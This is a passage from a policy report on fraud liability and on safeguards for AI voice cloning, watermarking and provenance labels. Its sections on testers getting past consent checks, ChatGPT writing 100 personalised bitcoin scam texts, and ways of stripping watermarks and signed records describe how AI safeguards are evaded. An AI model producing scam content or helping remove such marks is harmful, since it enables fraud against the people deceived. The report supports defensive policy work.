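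In Singapore, the first question is whether the bank imposed the 12-hour wait. If the thief activated a security token on a new phone and emptied her account within an hour, the bank probably didn't, and it would owe her $10,000. If the thief waited 12 hours and the bank sent every alert but she slept through them, the next question is whether the phone company's filters were working. In Australia after March 2027, she would complain to the bank or the phone company, and either could owe her compensation if it had failed in its duties.

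| What happened | Singapore | Australia from 31 March 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake text, and the bank failed in a duty | Bank pays $10,000 | Bank can be liable, and so can the phone company if it also failed |
| Fake text, and only the phone company failed | Phone company pays $10,000 | Phone company can be liable |
| Fake text, and nobody failed | She bears the loss | She bears the loss, unless a company refunds her voluntarily |
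| She saw a Facebook ad for a fake investment and sent $10,000 herself | She bears the loss | Platform can be liable if it didn't check the advertiser, and the bank if it ignored a risky payment |
| The same fake investment, but she sent $2,500 | She bears the loss | Automatic refund, if the proposal becomes law |

Suppose the bank and the phone company each have an independent one in five chance of having failed. There is then a 36% chance that at least one of them failed, so she recovers $3,600 on average and has a 64% chance of getting nothing. This protects victims much less than Britain's refund rule does.

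The biggest difference, shown in the fourth row, is whether the victim of a fake investment ad can claim against the platform that sold it. Singapore's framework would leave her with the whole loss, even if the platform had ignored every warning. Australia's would let her claim, but she would need evidence of what the platform knew about the advertiser, which only the platform has. The compliance statement could supply that evidence, but the platform writes the statement, so her claim would depend heavily on how hard AFCA presses for the records behind it.

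### Small advertisers, privacy, speech and private messages

If platforms charged advertisers for a $20 check, a baker who spends $50 a year on ads would pay 40% more, while a company that spends $50,000 would pay 0.04% more. Checking ads before publication could also delay a small shop's ad for a weekend sale. The Australian Treasury is asking for safeguards against both harms. The simplest would be for platforms to pay for the checks themselves, since $20 is small compared with the revenue from a regular advertiser. Exempting small advertisers would be a mistake, because scammers could split their spending among many small accounts.

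Privacy is a harder problem. Every platform that collects passports becomes a target for thieves, who could use the stolen documents to pass other companies' checks. Publishing an advertiser's name and location helps viewers but could expose someone who runs a business from home. A platform could reduce both risks by keeping a record that the person passed the check, deleting the document and showing viewers only the advertiser's country. But regulators who want platforms to recognise banned advertisers will probably want them to keep more information.

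The main danger to speech comes from verifying ordinary users, as Australia's draft would require for new ones. A whistleblower or someone criticising their government may need an account that can't be traced to them. Advertisers have a weaker claim to anonymity, and Meta has required identity documents for American political ads since 2018. But a charity that advertises help to a persecuted minority could be at risk if a hostile government obtained its verification records. Lowering the 95% threshold for banning advertisers would also affect speech. At 80%, up to one in five of the additional advertisers banned would be honest, if the software's estimates were accurate.

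Advertiser checks also don't stop scams that don't use ads. Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that its users encounter 22 billion "organic" scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and Marketplace listings, compared with 15 billion scam ads. Scammers who can't advertise may send more messages instead, and a platform that encrypts messages can't read them.

An identity check at sign-up would have done little in one Canadian case, because the scammer used a real person's account. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam to her friends. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with a trusted friend. At least four other military colleagues also lost money. Meta might have caught the hacker by verifying the account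 holder again, as Australia's draft would require after a change of contact details, or by reading the complaints. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before taking it down.

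## Duties on the makers of AI tools: consent checks and content labels

A platform can reject a scam advertisement only after somebody has made it. The company whose software produced the fake voice or face could have stepped in earlier, and one check there might protect everyone the scammer went on to contact. A company that clones voices can do four things:

- ask the owner of the voice to read out a sentence that changes each time, and compare the recording with both the sentence and the voice it is about to clone
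- refuse to imitate public figures or to speak scripts that match well-known scams
- take a payment card as well as an email address, and log which account made which file
- mark the audio so that software can later recognise it as AI-made

Consent checks and refusals can prevent a fake. Logs and marks only help people recognise or trace it afterwards.

### What testers got past

In early 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to use six companies' services to clone an employee's voice from public recordings. Brookman (2025) describes the results to a Senate committee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*.

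| Company | Consent check | Details needed to open an account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | More than a name and email |
| Speechify | Tick a box | Name, email or both |
| PlayHT | Tick a box | Name, email or both |
| Lovo | Tick a box | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | Speak a phrase, recorded live | More than a name and email |
| Descript | Record a set consent statement | Name, email or both |

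The researchers easily cloned a voice at the four companies that relied on a consent checkbox. According to NBC Miami, they also got past Resemble AI's check by playing a recording from a computer. Descript's spoken consent statement was harder to get around, although a scammer could use a rival's software to say it in the cloned voice. One company's consent check is therefore weaker while another company has none. Descript also collected so little information about its customers that anyone who misused its software would be hard to find.

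Consumer Reports chose free or cheap services with a range of safeguards, so its result of four out of six isn't an estimate for the whole market. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* had already found a consent checkbox at Lovo in 2024, next to an optional form for the contact details of the voice's owner.

A retest of Speechify in 2026 found little improvement, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which asks regulators to investigate the company. Speechify now told users to read a script aloud but accepted a recording of something else. The testers got its voices to perform a fake tax demand and a call from a grandchild begging for $5,000 in bail. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice and had it repeat a 2024 robocall that told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The cheapest plan with voice cloning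 cost $19 a month, billed annually at $228.

These allegations come from an advocacy group and concern one company, so they don't show whether the other five have improved. But anyone with $228 and a recording can repeat the test, which makes this duty unusually easy to enforce.

### Refusing to write or speak a scam

Refusals are harder to get right than consent checks. For *Scamplified*, a report by the same federation, Winters (2025) asked ChatGPT for urgent text messages requesting bitcoin. It wrote 30 versions with common names, American cities and real local hospitals, then expanded the list to 100. OpenAI's rules banned using its output for scams, but Winters calls this a "pinky promise" because it leaves compliance to the user. The newer models that have replaced the one Winters tried may refuse more often.

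Scam messages are hard to filter because they can use the same words as honest ones. "I'm in hospital and need money" might come from a scammer, a novelist, a fraud-awareness trainer or someone who really is in hospital. A filter strict enough to stop the scammer would also block the others. Refusing a request for 100 personalised versions makes more sense, because few honest people need them and AI makes them cheap to produce in bulk. Brookman cites research in which AI cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents.

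### Signed records

Provenance data is information attached to or hidden in a file that records its origin. The main standard for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The public usually sees these records under the name Content Credentials. Suppose an AI image generator that follows the standard makes a picture of a flat:

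1. The software writes a short record of which program made the picture, when, and that it used AI.
2. It runs the picture through a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different string. The software adds the string to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds, and attaches a certificate that identifies the company.
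4. A viewer's software recalculates the string, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers.

If someone alters the picture or the record, the check fails. But a scammer can remove the record instead of forging one, because it is only attached to the picture. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many apps drop it when they compress a photo.

The signature shows who signed the file, but it doesn't prove that the content is genuine. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. In September 2025, Nikon withdrew its camera certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

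### Hidden watermarks

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the content itself. For pictures, the developer trains two AI models together. One makes tiny changes to the pixels, and the other learns to tell changed pictures from unchanged ones. The developer crops, compresses and recolours the pictures before the second model sees them, so the first learns to make changes that survive these edits. The mark therefore usually survives a screenshot, but a scammer can often remove it by having another image generator lightly redraw the picture.

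Software marks text differently, through its choice of words. A chatbot builds a sentence one word or part of a word at a time, and several choices are often about equally good. The software uses a secret key to score each candidate, based on the words before it, and favours those with high scores. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's average score is suspiciously high.

In a simplified text watermark, each word scores 0 or 1, and the average score is 0.5 for ordinary text and 0.6 for watermarked text. Over n words, chance moves the average by about 0.5/√n. For a 400-word article that is 0.025, a quarter of the gap between the two averages, so a checker can detect the watermark. For a 25-word text message it is 0.1, as large as the gap, so the checker can't reliably tell whether the message is watermarked. Most scam texts are too short to carry a useful watermark, and translating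 or rewriting a longer text removes the watermark.

| What happens to the file | Signed record | Hidden watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| A messaging app compresses it | Often lost | Usually survives |
| Another AI tool redraws or rewrites it | Lost | Often lost |
| A scammer plays cloned speech down a phone line | Lost | May survive, but the listener has no way to check |
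| The scammer used a tool that adds no marks | Never there | Never there |

### Why a missing label proves nothing

Suppose a tenant thinks there is an even chance that a picture of a flat is an AI-made fake. Suppose also that 60% of such fakes come from tools that mark their output, and that half of the marks survive. Then 30% of fakes carry a readable mark. If the tenant checks and finds none, the chance of a fake falls only from 50% to 41%. If scammers avoid the tools that add marks, so that only 5% of fakes carry a readable one, the chance falls only to 49%.

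An AI label on a picture is strong evidence that AI made or altered it, but not that the listing is a scam, since an honest letting agent may have used AI to brighten a dark room. AI labels also won't expose a scammer who uses stolen photographs of a real flat.

A check that finds no mark could do harm if people take the result as proof that the content is real, as they might when an AI assistant misses a fake.

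### Who can read the labels

Anyone can upload a picture to a free website that reads Content Credentials, and LinkedIn displays a small icon on some pictures that have them. Since November 2025, Google's Gemini app has let people upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI made it, and Google added video a month later. Google's checker looks for Google's own watermark, so it won't flag a picture from a tool that uses a different watermark or none.

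People who want a thorough answer must therefore try several checkers. Trying five, at two minutes each, would take ten minutes, or $2.50 of a person's time at $15 an hour. Calling back on a known number costs the same and works whichever tool the scammer used.

The Gemini app works in dozens of languages, so language is less of an obstacle than it is with audio detectors. People who speak a language it doesn't cover have to use another one, and people with a basic phone or no data left can't use it at all. The cost of a phone is a bigger obstacle to proving that a picture is real. Google's Pixel 10, which started at $799 in 2025, signs every photograph its camera takes, but most people's phones don't.

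Marks on AI-generated voices are the hardest for the public to use. In an April 2026 letter to ElevenLabs, Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether the public or only the police could detect the company's marks (Joint Economic Committee of Congress, 2026). A public checker, like a detector, would not help during a live phone call, when there is no file to upload.

### What the law requires, and since when

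The EU and California both have laws on marking AI-generated content, and both delayed their starting dates. The EU did so in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. New AI systems still had to meet the marking duty from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That grace period has just ended, so it is too early to know how many companies comply.

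California's AI Transparency Act was due to start on 1 January 2026. A 2025 amendment moved the main duties to 2 August 2026 and added later ones for platforms and device makers.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must mark | Providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text | Providers with more than a million monthly users, for sound, images and video only |
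| Type of mark | One that software can read | A hidden mark identifying the provider, plus a visible label if the user wants one |
| Free checking tool | Article 50 doesn't require one | Required from each provider |
| Platforms | No equivalent duty in Article 50 | From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find |
| Cameras and phones | No duty | From 2028, new devices must offer to sign what they record |
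| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, for each day |

Both laws require marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a removable mark can still comply. California lets users choose whether to add a visible label, and a scammer will leave it off. The EU also requires people who use AI in their work to disclose any deepfakes they make with it, but a criminal is unlikely to do so.

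California's law will help ordinary people more directly, because it requires free checkers and will make platforms display what a file contains. A tenant looking at a listing on a large platform in 2027 might then see an AI label without looking for it. But the law covers only larger providers, and Congress could still override it. In July, Winters (2026) urged senators in *The AI Deception Machine* to reject any moratorium on state AI laws.

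### Should developers share the losses?

Laws that require AI content to be marked don't compensate people who are deceived by it. Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, propose sharing liability among the person who makes a deepfake, the company that developed the software and the platform that spreads it. They argue that pursuing only the person who made the deepfake rarely works, because scammers hide their identity, investigations are expensive and a criminal conviction requires proof of intent beyond reasonable doubt. They also propose requiring developers and platforms to get a licence before introducing their software.

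Developers have a strong claim to be the cheapest cost avoider for voice-cloning scams. Suppose a consent check takes an honest customer a minute, worth 25 cents, and costs the company 5 cents. If it stops 80% of scam clones, and each would have cost victims $1,000, the check prevents more in losses than it costs when more than about one clone in 2,700 is made for a scam. Checking ten million clones a year would cost $3 million, including customers' time, while having every American adult spend five minutes agreeing on a family code word would take about $330 million worth of time.

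Some honest customers would fail the consent check. Someone who has lost their voice to illness, for example, may want to clone it from old recordings but can't read out a new sentence. A company would need staff to handle such cases, which would raise the cost a little.

Scammers can also switch to tools without these safeguards. Winters's 2025 report concedes that people can build their own tools with no moderation, and that these are much harder to track. Resemble AI, one of the six companies in the Consumer Reports test, has itself released a voice-cloning model, Chatterbox, that anyone can download. The model adds a watermark as its last step, but anyone who runs it on their own computer can delete that line of code. Starting in 2027, California will forbid sites that host models from knowingly offering ones that don't add marks, but the ban won't affect copies people already have or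 stop sites abroad that ignore the law.

Suppose three quarters of the scammers blocked by the consent check then switch to a downloaded model or a foreign service. The check would prevent only 20% of scam clones, but requiring it would still be worth the cost if more than about one clone in 670 were for a scam. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

Holding a developer liable for losses requires proof that its software made the voice. Such proof was possible for the Biden robocall, which reached thousands of people and left recordings to analyse. The political consultant behind it faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine. A call to one family usually leaves no recording. If 10% of victims had a recording, half of the cloned voices came from companies able to recognise their own audio, and half of the identifying marks in that audio survived the phone line, investigators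 could trace 2.5% of cases. A developer liable for the full loss in each of those cases would expect to pay 2.5 cents for every dollar lost, too little to change its behaviour much.

Liability without a strict marking duty would reward companies that don't mark their audio, because marking makes a company easier to trace. Courts have faced a similar tracing problem with medicines. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several manufacturers of the drug DES, which her mother had taken, although she couldn't tell whose pills they were. Each manufacturer's liability depended on its share of the market. Applied to voice cloning, that rule would make careful and careless companies liable on the same terms, unless those that passed a consent test paid less. It also wouldn't cover downloaded models.

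For cloned voices, requiring companies to check consent looks better than making them cover a share of the losses. A regulator can test compliance in an afternoon by subscribing to a tool and trying to clone a recorded voice, without waiting for a victim or tracing a call. Winters asked Congress in 2026 testimony to require such checks before companies let users clone a real person's voice.

American regulators have recently moved the other way. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that could mass-produce fake reviews, on the theory that Rytr supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception (Inside Privacy, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*). Winters's 2025 report recommended using the same theory against other AI companies. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order, objecting to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could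 be used in a problematic manner" (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

The FTC's objection is somewhat persuasive for a general writing tool, which has many honest uses and can't distinguish real customer reviews from invented ones, but less so for a company that clones people's voices without asking them. A second obstacle is Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the law shouldn't protect Speechify, because the company's software creates the audio itself.

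### Paying to look genuine

If people can remove the labels from fakes, institutions may ask honest people to prove they are real, and some of that proof will cost money. This has already happened on social media, where verification badges used to mean that a platform had checked who an account belonged to. X, formerly Twitter, then began selling them for a monthly fee.

Just Security's *What Happens When We Get What We Pay for* describes how an AI-made picture of an explosion at the Pentagon went viral in May 2023 and the American stock market briefly dipped. The picture spread partly because an account called "Bloomberg Feed" shared it. The account had a verification badge but no connection with Bloomberg News. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it sold the badge without properly checking who was buying it.

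Meta's paid badge included an identity check but cost at least $12 a month when it launched. LinkedIn's check was free but required some users to give biometric data to a partner company. X promoted posts from paying accounts. Just Security points out that this could favour the Taliban, who bought badges, over Afghan activists who couldn't afford them.

The article treats verification as a public good because the readers of an air-raid alert benefit from knowing it is real, whether or not the person posting it would pay for a badge. By that reasoning, platforms should pay to verify the accounts people rely on in emergencies. The argument is harder to extend to other users, since a platform that verified everyone for free would also have to hold their identity documents.

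Signed photographs could create the same divide. Adobe's free tool lets people sign their pictures, but a signature added later doesn't show that a camera took the picture. Someone who needs that proof has to own a phone recent enough to sign pictures as it takes them. If insurers, employers or courts began to distrust unsigned pictures, a tenant photographing damp with a ten-year-old phone would need other evidence, while a landlord with a new phone would not.
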